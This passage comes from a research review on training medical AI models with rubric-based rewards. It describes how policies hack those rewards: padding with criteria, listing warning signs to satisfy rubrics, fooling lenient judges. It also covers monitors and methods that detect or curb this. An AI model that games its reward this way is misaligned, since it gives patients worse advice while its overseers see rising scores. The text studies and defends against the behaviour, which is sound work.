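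The researchers split the bundles in HealthBench Professional this way and had the same judges regrade the same answers. Scores fell by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100 in conversations with an "at least one of" bundle, depending on the answering model and the judge, and rose by 18.9 points in conversations with an "all of" bundle. If the judges had only become stricter or more lenient, both sets of scores would have moved in the same direction. Across the whole benchmark, splitting every bundle lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking.

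Splitting the "at least one of" bundles had different effects on other benchmarks. On MentalHealthBench, where 53% of these bundles are penalties, it raised most scores slightly. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), which takes its cases from online consultations, it mostly changed scores by less than one point.

A rubric that ranks models stably can still be unsafe for training. GRPO compares answers that may differ only in how many warning signs they mention. A criterion worded "at least one of" gives no extra reward for a second sign, and one worded "all of" gives no reward until the list is complete, unless the judge wrongly credits a partial list. That was the most common judge mistake in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Dixit and Hosseini didn't train a policy, so how much a policy would exploit the wording is untested.

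They recommend splitting bundles, but acknowledge that the original wording may be what the physician intended. Splitting seems right for the back pain answer because each sign helps the reader. But a criterion for a gout attack might accept any one of three drugs. Splitting it would give the most points to an answer that recommends all three, although the patient may need only one.

### Planting errors in answers

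A rubric can miss a dangerous mistake even when its criteria are perfectly worded. Also in September 2026, Farrow and colleagues tested this by planting errors in answers and checking whether the score fell.

They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 and a list of 13 error types, such as wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. Two models selected the types that could apply to each answer. A third model then inserted one error and left the rest of the answer unchanged. A program checked the size of the edit, and another model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect care. The researchers scored both versions with each benchmark's own rubric and usual judge.

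Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. So most of the errors were serious, but the rubrics usually missed them:

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
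| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect rubric would give 1. The 31.1% probably overstates how often HealthBench's rubrics detected the error. An edit can change a judge's verdict by accident, and if these changes favour both versions equally often, the rubrics detected only about 20% of the errors. HealthBench Professional did worst, probably because two criteria can cover very little of an answer.

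Detection depended on whether the physician who wrote the rubric could have foreseen the error. These are some of the results for HealthBench:

| Planted error | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |
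| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |

Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or threshold said it could change care, but the rubrics rarely caught these errors. Reviewers thought invented evidence would change care only half the time. Nobody had verified the originals, so they may also have contained errors.

Judges detect errors better when the criteria state specific facts. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues compared a generic rubric with detailed ones built by RubricHub's method. The detailed rubrics raised the AUROC from 0.583 to 0.785 with Qwen3-14B as judge, but only from 0.794 to 0.826 with the stronger GPT-4.1. Specific criteria therefore seem most useful with the weaker judges common in training. But the model that wrote the detailed rubrics was given the source of the correct answer, and the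 false answers were wrong on the main point, which is easier to foresee than a wrong dose mentioned in passing.

A policy could exploit these gaps, although Farrow and colleagues didn't test this in training. If two answers are identical except that one gives ten times the right dose, and both get the same score, GRPO doesn't discourage the overdose. The growing number of false claims in Mahmoud and colleagues' trained models is consistent with such exploitation but doesn't prove it.

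A strict rule against dangerous errors helps only with the errors it lists. In *GAPS*, any critical error listed in the rubric sets the score to zero, but the rubrics list only about two per question. Checking each claim against a web search can catch errors the rubric doesn't list. When Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs of answers that the rubrics had scored equally, it flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of those were real mistakes. Using this check as a reward might teach a model to avoid true statements that are hard to find online.

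### Adjusting scores for length

Longer answers can meet more criteria, so HealthBench Professional adjusts for length:

adjusted score = rubric score − 0.00294 × (characters − 2,000)

An answer scored out of 100 loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. In the version that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues took from OpenAI's code, answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

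Adjusting scores for answer length can change which model looks better. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned several models on medical answers without reinforcement learning, and the models' answers became longer. The largest model's HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, but only from 35.7% to 40.3% after adjustment. Another of their models scored 1.4 points above Google's MedGemma before adjustment and 2.2 points below it after.

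Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work at the health software company TietAI, object that the penalty isn't a neutral measure of quality. When they told their medical system to write shorter answers, the average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. Its score on HealthBench Professional rose by 1.06 points with GPT-5.4 as judge but fell by 1.86 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both changes are within sampling error, so the difference between the judges could be due to chance.

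The length penalty doesn't depend on the judge. Cutting 1,594 characters should have added about 4.7 points, but the score under GPT-5.4 rose by only 1.06, which suggests that the shorter answers lost about 3.6 points of rubric credit. They lost credit under Gemini too, so the judges may disagree less than the opposite signs of their score changes suggest. The lost credit could have been for useful advice or for padding that happened to match a criterion.

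The length penalty also seems too weak to stop criterion stuffing, though nobody has tested this in training. In a rubric with two positive criteria of equal weight, each is worth 50 points, so a policy could write 17,000 extra characters to meet one and still break even. With eleven such criteria, the limit is about 3,100 characters each. The penalty discourages text that meets no criterion but allows long additions that meet one. Unless the developer caps or removes the bonus for short answers, an empty reply could also gain almost 6 points.

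A stronger length penalty might lead models to leave out caveats, references and contraindications that a patient needs. Cruz and Rey-Blanco propose having clinicians judge answers of different lengths to find out where extra text stops helping, and excluding references from the length count. Their own system wrote long answers, so they had an interest in a milder penalty, but only clinicians' judgments could show whether the penalty should start at 2,000 characters.

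## What clinicians find in models trained by reinforcement learning

Almost all the evidence that rubric training can make medical advice worse comes from language models comparing answers. An audit in which clinicians grade the answers themselves could show whether those models were right. In August 2026, Google published an audit in which clinicians strongly preferred the trained model.

### What a sound audit needs

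An audit of training should compare the same model before and after it. Two different products also differ in size, data and instructions, any of which could explain why one gives better advice. Clinicians should see the answers in random order and without the models' names, so that they can't favour the model they expect to be better.

Graders need to score harm and omissions separately from style, because an overall preference may not reflect them. A clinician may prefer a thorough, well-organized answer to a brief one without noticing that the thorough one contains a wrong dose. Omissions, such as a missing test, are even harder to notice, so graders need a list of the actions each case requires.

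Measuring harm also takes more cases than measuring preference, because harmful answers are rarer. Ninety-seven comparisons are enough to detect a strong preference. If two models were equally good and there were no ties, one of them would win 59 or more only about 4% of the time. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which the rate of unsafe answers to 222 patient questions ranged from 5% to 13% across models. If training halved the rate from 10% to 5%, an audit would need about 430 answers from the model before training and another 430 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would need somewhat fewer if both versions tended to fail on the same questions. Even if clinicians found no harmful answers in 97 cases, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

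An audit should also report how often the clinicians disagreed. If they often prefer different answers to the same question, one clinician's verdict is weak evidence of which answer is better in that case, although an average over many cases can still be reliable.

### How ResidencyRL was trained

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to conduct whole consultations by text. A second copy of the model played the patient in about 57,000 invented cases. In one, a 33-year-old woman's lips have swollen overnight. She mentions "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if asked directly. The pill is lisinopril, which can cause dangerous swelling, so a model that doesn't ask for the name is likely to mistake the reaction for an allergy. In the published example, the model asks, identifies the drug reaction, and recommends that she stop taking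 the drug and go to an emergency department.

After each consultation, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the conversation and the model's written plan on 26 axes, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 5. The axes fall into six areas:

reward = (2D + 3M + I + C + N + S) / 3 − penalties

Here, D is diagnosis, M is management (the plan for tests, treatment and follow-up), I is history-taking, C is communication, N is the written notes and S is conversational style. Each is an average between 0 and 1, so a perfect consultation earns 3 points. The model loses 2 points for inventing a clinical finding and 3 for recommending something contraindicated (harmful for that patient). In adversarial cases, where the patient may hide or play down symptoms, it also loses 3 points for missing a warning sign and 3 for too little urgency.

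These penalties are large compared with the reward for thoroughness. Taking a full social history instead of none adds only 0.08 points, so one invented finding removes as many points as 24 such improvements would add. A contraindicated drug cancels the reward for an otherwise perfect consultation. However, the total penalty can't exceed 3 points, so after one such mistake, further mistakes add no penalty.

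GRPO then trained the model on these scores, as in the experiments where rubric training made advice worse.

### What the clinicians preferred

For the audit, clinicians designed 299 new cases, and board-certified physicians reviewed pairs of consultations from 100 of them. Liévin and colleagues excluded three cases because of discrepancies in the simulated patient's behavior. The physicians saw the consultations in random order, without the models' names. Both models ran in the same supporting software, which Google had tuned for the untrained model, so any advantage from the software should have gone to that model.

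For each pair, the physicians rated eight qualities from −2 (the untrained model was much better) to +2 (the trained model was much better):

| Quality | Preferred the trained model | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of information gathering | 90.7% | +1.42 |
| Overall impression | 87.6% | +1.21 |
| Appropriateness of the management plan | 75.3% | +0.93 |
| Diagnostic assessment | 66.0% | +0.89 |
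| Natural conversation | 47.4% | +0.56 |
| Safety of the management plan | 42.3% | +0.53 |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | +0.33 |

The eighth quality was accuracy, meaning the absence of invented content. The physicians rated 77.3% of pairs as equal on this, and the average of +0.07 was not significantly different from zero. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, model judges found many more false claims after rubric training. ResidencyRL seems to have avoided that problem, as far as physicians reading the consultations could tell.

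The physicians preferred the untrained model on safety in only three cases and rated the two models equal in 53. Liévin and colleagues take the ties as a sign that both models rarely made unsafe recommendations, but a comparative rating can't show that, because two equally dangerous plans would also tie.

The individual cases partly explain the preference. One man reported that he had twice been unable to speak properly that morning. His speech had returned to normal, but such episodes can be a warning of a stroke. The untrained model ended the consultation after one round of medical questions, then filled its notes with illnesses and medicines he had never mentioned. The trained model asked about his medical history, drugs and family over about ten turns, then sent him to an emergency department. Such a delay poses no risk to a simulated patient, but the reviewing physician, who preferred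 the trained model's history and plan, questioned whether a patient in that position should answer more questions or go to hospital at once.

Oncologists also reviewed 100 consultations about cancer, a field the training did not cover. In a blinded comparison, they preferred the trained model's histories and explanations, though the paper gives no win rates. But they found that the model repeatedly asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm someone who has just learned they may have cancer.

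### Why training may have worked better here

ResidencyRL differs from the failed experiments in several ways at once. It started from a much stronger model than the small Qwen policies, and its judge was given the true diagnosis for every case. Much of the reward came from graded judgments of quality rather than yes-or-no checks for particular items, and some errors carried large penalties. The model also had to ask for information, so it couldn't reach the right diagnosis just by writing more.

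The reward is still a weighted sum, so adding up scores doesn't always make advice worse. But nobody has published a run without the penalties, with the diagnosis hidden from the judge, or with a weaker model, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. Liévin and colleagues tested whether examples could replace training. Putting five of the best training consultations in the untrained model's prompt raised its management score from 0.825 to only 0.843, while training raised it to 0.927.

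The model still tended to earn reward in easy ways. Liévin and colleagues report that, without a limit on length, the model asks about exhaustive lists of symptoms instead of following up the likely causes. This resembles criterion stuffing, but with questions instead of statements. They added a penalty that starts at 0.1 points after 30 turns and reaches 1 point at 40. Even with the penalty, the median consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23.

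Training was also short, so they say it is unclear what more training on such a reward would do. Short training can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 4B policy's answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* became much less appropriate within 50 steps.

### What the audit leaves open

The paper doesn't report how many physicians took part or how often they agreed. There were 97 evaluations of 97 cases, so each case was probably rated once. Random disagreement can't explain the result, since it would pull the preference towards 50%. A shared preference for thoroughness could explain part of it, because the trained model won most often on completeness, and physicians who value a full history may have let completeness influence their overall impression.

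Gains were smaller on tests with known diagnoses. On 200 *AgentClinic* cases from real hospital records, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 53.5% to 60.0%, and on 215 exam-style cases it rose from 81.4% to 85.6%. Neither increase was statistically significant, so the evidence that training improved diagnosis is weaker than the evidence that it improved history-taking.

The audit also compares an automatic score with clinicians' preferences, which is rare. The trained model's median gain on rubrics written for each case was 0.61 points on a five-point scale where physicians preferred it, and still 0.31 in the 12 cases where they preferred the untrained model or saw no difference. Liévin and colleagues think the score favored the trained model because training had optimized that model against similar automatic scores, and they cite Goodhart's law. Twelve cases are too few to measure this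 bias well, but they suggest that the score exaggerated a real improvement.

According to the training judge, the trained model still missed a warning sign in 31.5% of adversarial cases, down from 45.5% before training. It assigned too little urgency in 4.5% of them, compared with 4.0% before training. Physicians judged 99 of 100 simulated encounters realistic, but even a realistic simulation can't show whether a patient would have recovered. Liévin and colleagues call for studies with real patients.

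### When physicians grade something else

Some papers about rubric training involve many physicians who never grade the trained model's answers. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Ant Group, recruited 111 physicians to improve the training data. Three physicians chose the better of two answers, both written by other models, to each of 7,034 medical questions. All three agreed on 55.2% of the questions (kappa 0.47), so any two agreed about 70% of the time, but physicians matched the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time.

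GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric for each question, and two physicians revised it until both accepted it. The drafting prompt asked for criteria in "positive, additive form", which encourages criteria that check whether an answer contains something. The physicians' work took 632 hours, or 5.4 minutes per question. If that total covers every step, the 5.4 minutes included three comparisons of the answers and at least two reviews of the rubric, which left little time to check doses or look up guidelines.

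Lyu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on the draft rubrics and another on the rubrics as revised by physicians. The model trained on the revised rubrics scored higher on HealthBench, 51.0% against 46.9%, but lower on a separate test of medical safety and ethics, 81.7 against 85.3. The untrained model scored well below both, at 40.6% and 66.1. Lyu and colleagues credit the physicians' revisions with reducing reward hacking but don't measure it. In the February 2026 version of the paper, all the scores for the trained models come from automatic benchmarks.

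In *ConRub-Med*, medical experts rated only the criteria. Zhu and colleagues built consensus rubrics from criteria that three language models had proposed independently, and compared them with rubrics from a single model. Two experts, who didn't know the source, rated 136 criteria of each kind for 17 questions. Each expert judged 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86.8% and 86.0% of the single-model criteria. The consensus criteria were no less repetitive and no more likely to be limited to one thing each.

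The experts agreed on the relevance of 93% of the criteria, but the kappa was only 0.48, because they judged nearly all the criteria relevant and chance alone would have produced high agreement. Their ratings support the claim that the criteria are relevant, but can't show whether a policy trained on those rubrics gives good advice, since a model can satisfy a relevant criterion with a passing mention.

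*ProMedical* used licensed physicians to build a test for reward models. They checked answers to 795 prompts against detailed rubrics. Their agreement (weighted kappa of 0.88) was much higher than in *ClinAlign*, perhaps because they applied specific criteria instead of choosing the better answer overall. Even with high agreement, the criteria may omit something that matters to a patient.

### Harm from missing advice

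*First, do NOHARM* (2025) measures harm more directly. Its 1,100 tasks cover ten specialties and are based on cases in which a primary care doctor consults a specialist. Experts made 12,747 annotations of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, an average of three per action. The benchmark can therefore penalize a model both for recommending a harmful action and for omitting a necessary one.

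The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so counting only false or dangerous statements would have missed most of them. The clinical tools did better than the general models, and having several models work together improved the general models' results.

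These figures don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the systems differ in size, training data, instructions and access to sources, and the benchmark doesn't compare one model before and after training. A high rate of omissions might come from reinforcement learning, missing medical knowledge or an instruction to keep answers short. The same project included a randomized study of 101 US physicians, who performed better with AI assistance than with conventional resources. That result doesn't cover patients, who may follow bad advice that a doctor could reject.

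The omissions also complicate the case against rubric training, because presence criteria reward a model for including more. Training on them could therefore reduce omissions even while it adds padding and false claims. It could also leave the most important omission in place. For example, a long answer about a sudden headache might never tell the person to go to hospital. Only an audit that grades omissions and harmful statements separately, before and after training, could show which effect is larger.

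*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions separately from harm from recommendations, but it uses a language model as the grader. All six models tested had higher average scores for omissions, between 0.79 and 2.28, than for recommendations, where four of them scored below 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for recommendations, a pattern that would fit evasive hedging. The grader, Claude Opus, was also one of the models tested and received the lowest omission score, so clinicians need to confirm the ranking.

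### How many audits test for reward hacking

The table includes OpenAI's review of mental health answers, in which clinicians read a newly trained model's answers but compared them with a different model's.

| Study | What clinicians assessed | Same model before and after training? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liévin and colleagues, general care | 97 pairs of simulated consultations | Yes | Preferred the trained model in 87.6% |
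| Liévin and colleagues, cancer care | 100 simulated cases | Yes | Better histories, but too many questions at once |
| OpenAI, mental health | More than 1,800 answers | No, GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers |
| Lyu and colleagues | 7,034 pairs of other models' answers | No | Unanimous on 55.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 272 criteria | No, criteria only | Consensus criteria more often relevant |
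| *First, do NOHARM* | 4,249 possible actions | No, 24 different systems | Potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases |

None of these studies directly tests for the kinds of reward hacking found in the training experiments. Liévin and colleagues come closest. They had physicians look for invented content and compared the physicians' preferences with an automatic score. But the physicians didn't check whether the judge had credited the model with things it never did, or whether the model mentioned items without using them.

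In a direct test, clinicians would assess answers from several checkpoints of one training run, shown in random order. Some would decide whether each answer met the criteria that the training judge had marked as met. Others, without seeing the rubric, would record harmful statements, missing actions and unwarranted certainty. If the training score kept rising while the clinicians' assessments did not improve, that would be strong evidence of reward hacking. At the $24 an hour that Lyu and colleagues paid, having three clinicians each spend ten minutes on every one of 430 pairs of answers would cost about $5,200, though doctors in many countries charge far more.

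## Detecting and limiting reward hacking during training

In the runs with a weak judge, the training score kept rising after the answers had stopped improving, so a developer couldn't have used it to decide when to stop training. Having three frontier models regrade every checkpoint would reveal the problem, but it would be expensive.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that requires fewer resources, the self-internalization gap. A policy scores far higher when it can see the rubric. If training teaches the policy what rubrics ask for, it should become more likely to write the answers it gives with the rubric even when it can't see the rubric.

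To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write 10 answers to each of 300 test questions. They then calculate each answer's probability under the same policy, with and without the rubric in the prompt.

gap = average of (ℓ without rubric − ℓ with rubric)

Here, ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. Suppose the policy gives each token a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is then ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap of zero would mean that seeing the rubric makes no difference to ℓ.

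In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two measures that climb and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing is better evidence. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while with the strong judge it kept closing to the end. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it would not have shown when to stop. A developer could therefore save checkpoints and go back to the one with the smallest gap.

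The signal also worked for larger policies trained on medical prompts with the weak judge. The checkpoint chosen by the gap matched the panel's best for the 7B and 14B models and was 75 steps too early for the 32B model. Checkpoints chosen this way had panel scores at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for those chosen by training score.

The gap could also shrink because the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the weak-judge runs. In medicine, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, so the policy was moving towards a stable target.

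But the target is still the rubric, so the gap measures how well the policy has learned the criteria and can't be used to detect a missing criterion. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing even though judges without a rubric preferred the base model's answers to the trained model's.

### An agent that reads training logs

The agent that Wang and colleagues tested on their CHERRL runs looks for changes in the policy's answers during training. It receives each prompt, answer, rubric, total score and training step, but not the separate bonus for the planted feature. It can read samples, count phrases and run its own analyses. It usually compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the policy has learned to exploit, and then checks the steps in between to find when the exploit began.

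The table compares its estimates with the reference onset for each run. The simpler monitor is a language model that reads three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, including the policy's reasoning, and judges each step separately.

| Training data and planted feature | Reference onset | Agent | Simpler monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 86 | Missed |
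| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent detected all six, and its estimates of the onset were off by at most seven steps in the medical runs. Its largest error, 82 steps, came in a run where the format spread so gradually that the onset could fall anywhere from step 301 to step 443 under other reasonable thresholds. The simpler monitor missed all three medical runs. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when most answers start to include it.

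General coding agents also detected all six cases but were less accurate about their timing. With the same underlying model, Claude Code's timing errors totaled 198 steps, compared with 120 for the specialized agent. Each agent costs about five or six cents per run.

The agent can date a hack correctly and still misidentify it. In the HealthBench tone run, it identified the hack as padding with commentary about the answer, but the planted feature was a polite or reassuring closing. A developer who acted on that diagnosis might fix the wrong thing. All six logs contained reward hacking, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features are also easier to see in a response than a wrong dose, which looks much like a right one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that subtler hacks may require stronger outside evaluation or human auditors.

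### Rewriting the rubric during training

Developers can stop training when they detect reward hacking, but they need a better reward to train further. Some fixes set new scoring rules before training, such as ProRubric's grouped criteria, deductions for length and rewards for calibration. Others change the rubric during training as the policy learns to exploit it.

Online rubric elicitation, an early method of this kind, compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and turns the differences into new criteria. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *CARE* that neither answer has to be good, so the new criteria may describe accidental differences. In their method, GPT-4.1 is shown the rubric and writes a reference answer before training. The policy's highest-scoring answer is then compared with that reference.

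A judge then decides whether the policy met each credited criterion in substance or through a loophole. If it finds a loophole, it rewrites the criterion or adds a "resist" criterion that forbids the trick. Otherwise, it adds a criterion based on the most important difference in quality between the two answers.

reward = share of criteria met × V

V is 0 if the answer breaks any resist criterion and 1 otherwise. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. The new criterion required a broadcast script.

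Li and colleagues tested CARE on general requests, not medical ones. With ordinary rubric training, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against the GPT-4.1 answers peaked around step 100 and then fell. With CARE, it rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300, with almost the same results in three separate runs. The win rate also rose against a different model's answers, which CARE had not used in training. Each training step took 41% longer with CARE.

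CARE's loophole repairs depended on giving the judge reference answers. A policy trained with only the half of CARE that repairs loopholes scored 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, when the judge had reference answers and 77.4 when it didn't. Ordinary training with a fixed rubric scored 81.2, and online rubric elicitation scored 79.0. Human reviewers who checked 200 cases agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions when it had a reference and 67.1% when it didn't. Rewriting a rubric based on poor diagnoses can therefore be worse than leaving it alone. In medicine, the reference answer could itself be wrong, and the judge might then mistake a correct answer for reward hacking.

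In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested rubric rewriting on medical questions. Their system keeps a record of past problems and rubric changes. At each step, one model examines the policy's answers for signs of reward hacking and for flaws in the rubric. GPT-5.1 then summarizes the findings, looks up similar problems from earlier in training and edits the criteria.

With this system, Qwen2.5-7B's HealthBench score rose from 22.7 to 36.0, compared with 33.0 for the best rival method. Without the record of past problems, the score reached 34.1. The editing runs in the background and adds only about 5% to training time, but in the version with one rubric for all prompts it uses 2.7 million tokens per step, or more than a billion over 400 steps.

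The rubric may not have to keep changing during training. Wu and colleagues trained a new copy of the model from the start on the finished shared rubric, without further edits. It scored 35.5 on HealthBench, the same as the model whose rubric kept changing. A model trained on the unedited first rubric scored 33.7. When each prompt had its own rubric, continual editing scored only 0.2 points higher, well within the variation between repeated tests. On medical questions, the benefit seems to come from better criteria rather than from updating them as the policy changes. A developer might be able to rewrite the rubric once and reuse it, although Wu and colleagues warn that a different model may exploit different weaknesses.

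### One cycle, worked through

In an invented example, a parent writes: "My four-year-old has had diarrhoea and vomiting since yesterday. What should I do?" The rubric has four equally weighted criteria: the answer should recommend small, frequent sips of rehydration solution, mention dehydration, say when to get medical help, and advise against anti-diarrhoea medicine.

The policy's best answer meets all four criteria and scores 1.00, but its only advice on medical help is "see a doctor if you are worried". The reference answer advises the parent to get help today if the child has passed no urine for many hours or is hard to wake. The judge finds that the policy's answer meets the wording of the third criterion but not its purpose, and changes the criterion to "Names at least three signs that the child needs medical help today." The policy's answer fails the new criterion, so its score falls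 to 0.75.

When the prompt comes up again, the policy lists 25 signs under "Get help today", including mild thirst. The response scores 1.00, although most children with a stomach bug are thirsty and the list would send nearly all of them to a clinic. The judge then adds the resist criterion "Does not describe ordinary symptoms, such as mild thirst, as urgent", which lowers the response's score to zero.

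On the third pass, the policy keeps the list but introduces it with "Some of these may need help today, so ask a pharmacist which apply to your child." A lenient judge could decide that this names three urgent signs and calls none of the ordinary ones urgent. That would bring the score back to 1.00, even though the parent still wouldn't know when to get help.

The rubric repair may also come too late. In CARE's experiments, each prompt appeared about once every 94 steps in a 300-step run, and a rewritten rubric took effect only when its prompt next appeared. Changes made at a prompt's last appearance therefore never affected the policy's training on that prompt.

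The ban on calling thirst urgent would also cause harm if the developer applied it to every prompt, as one version of AMARIS does with its criteria. Unusual thirst in a vomiting child with diabetes can be a sign of an emergency, and an answer that correctly called it urgent would get a score of zero.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Rubrics can also be improved before training, by making them better at ranking strong answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes at the top of the scale do the most damage. In the standard theory, training changes the probability of an answer as follows:

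new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 0.9 gains about 55 times as much as one that scores 0.5. An undeserved 0.9 therefore pushes the policy hard in the wrong direction, while misranking two poor answers has little effect.

The method collects 16 answers to each prompt from several strong models and scores them with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 then compares the top two and adds or refines a criterion to capture the difference between them, and the process repeats. In one medical case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied, and the new criterion required the answer to state that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

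Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts. Its HealthBench score was 17.2 before training, 30.0 after training with the first rubrics and 35.1 with the refined ones. Its win rate against a stronger version of the model rose from 21.7% with the first rubrics to 34.4% with the refined ones.

In longer runs, the refined rubrics delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. The win rate and the HealthBench score peaked early and then fell quickly with the first rubrics, but fell only late in training with the refined ones. The refined rubrics were still poor at ranking strong answers, matching GPT-4.1's preference in 47.9% of pairs, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

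GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so the win rates partly reflect how well the policy learned to match GPT-4.1's preferences. The imaging criterion also rewards mentioning a scan, so a policy could learn to recommend urgent scans to people who don't need them.

### Random omission and prerequisites

*Rubric Dropout*, by Yang and colleagues, randomly leaves criteria out of the reward, so the policy can't rely on any one of them to earn points. This requires no extra model and no expert time. But it doesn't change which habits score highest on average. Suppose a reminder to see a doctor earns 5 points and each criterion has an 80% chance of counting. The reminder then earns 4 points on average, as does meeting any other criterion worth 5. Random omission also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

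Lv and colleagues' GEAR changes what earns reward by cutting the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite is probably unmet. In the example of the sick child, a developer could make "says what to do if a warning sign appears" a strong prerequisite for credit on the list of signs. GEAR works only if someone has identified the right prerequisites, and it would not penalize the list of 25 signs if the answer also said what to do about them.

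### Training without a judge

Rubric-guided self-distillation removes the judge from training altogether. Rezaei and colleagues use two copies of the same model. The student sees only the question and writes one answer. The teacher, which never changes, sees the question and the rubric. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's:

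loss = average over tokens of D(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities)

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The student learns from the difference between a model with the rubric and one without it, the same difference that the self-internalization gap uses as a warning sign. The student also gets guidance on every token, whereas GRPO gives one score for the whole answer.

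Across four small models and two medical tests, this method raised scores by 6.1 points on average, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as judge. It did not need the million or so judge calls that GRPO used. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reached its best score with answers about half as long as GRPO's, which suggests less padding.

HealthBench alone gives a less favourable result:

| Model | Before training | GRPO with a judge | Self-distillation |
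|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.3 | 24.0 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 32.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.2 | 37.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.6 | 41.4 | 42.2 |

Self-distillation did worse on three of the four models and brought no gain on one. Rezaei and colleagues also found that GRPO with a stronger judge could outperform it.

The policy can still learn the rubric's faults, even though there is no judge whose mistakes it could exploit. If the rubric rewards naming ten possible causes, the teacher will probably name ten, and the student will learn to do the same. The teacher also has no more medical knowledge than the student.

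### Costs and confirmation

The gains in this table come from different models and baselines, so their sizes aren't comparable.

| Method | What it needs | Gain on medical tests |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | Reliable reference answers, a capable judge and 41% more time per step | Not tested |
| AMARIS | Two further models and billions of tokens for a few runs | HealthBench 36.0, against 33.0 for the best rival |
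| *Chasing the Tail* | Answers from several strong models before training | HealthBench 35.1, against 30.0 with the first rubrics |
| GEAR | A list of prerequisites and an estimate of whether each holds | HealthBench conversations 62.9, against 56.7 with a plain sum |
| Self-distillation | A second copy of the policy, but no judge | Average gain of 6.1 points, against 5.9 for GRPO |

No clinicians confirmed these gains. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but models applied them, and a higher score doesn't prove that reward hacking has decreased. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on those criteria rose while the advice became less appropriate. None of the medical results in the table includes a rubric-free comparison with the untrained model, the test that exposed the problem under a strong judge.

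These methods are attractive partly because they don't require clinicians' time, but this means that nobody with medical training checks the new criteria. Physicians in *ClinAlign* spent 5.4 minutes per question. At that rate, reviewing one rewrite for each of RubricHub's 12,519 medical training prompts would take about 1,130 hours. Reviewing only the criteria that can cancel the whole reward would take less time and catch the errors most likely to distort training.

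## Judging advice by what happens afterwards

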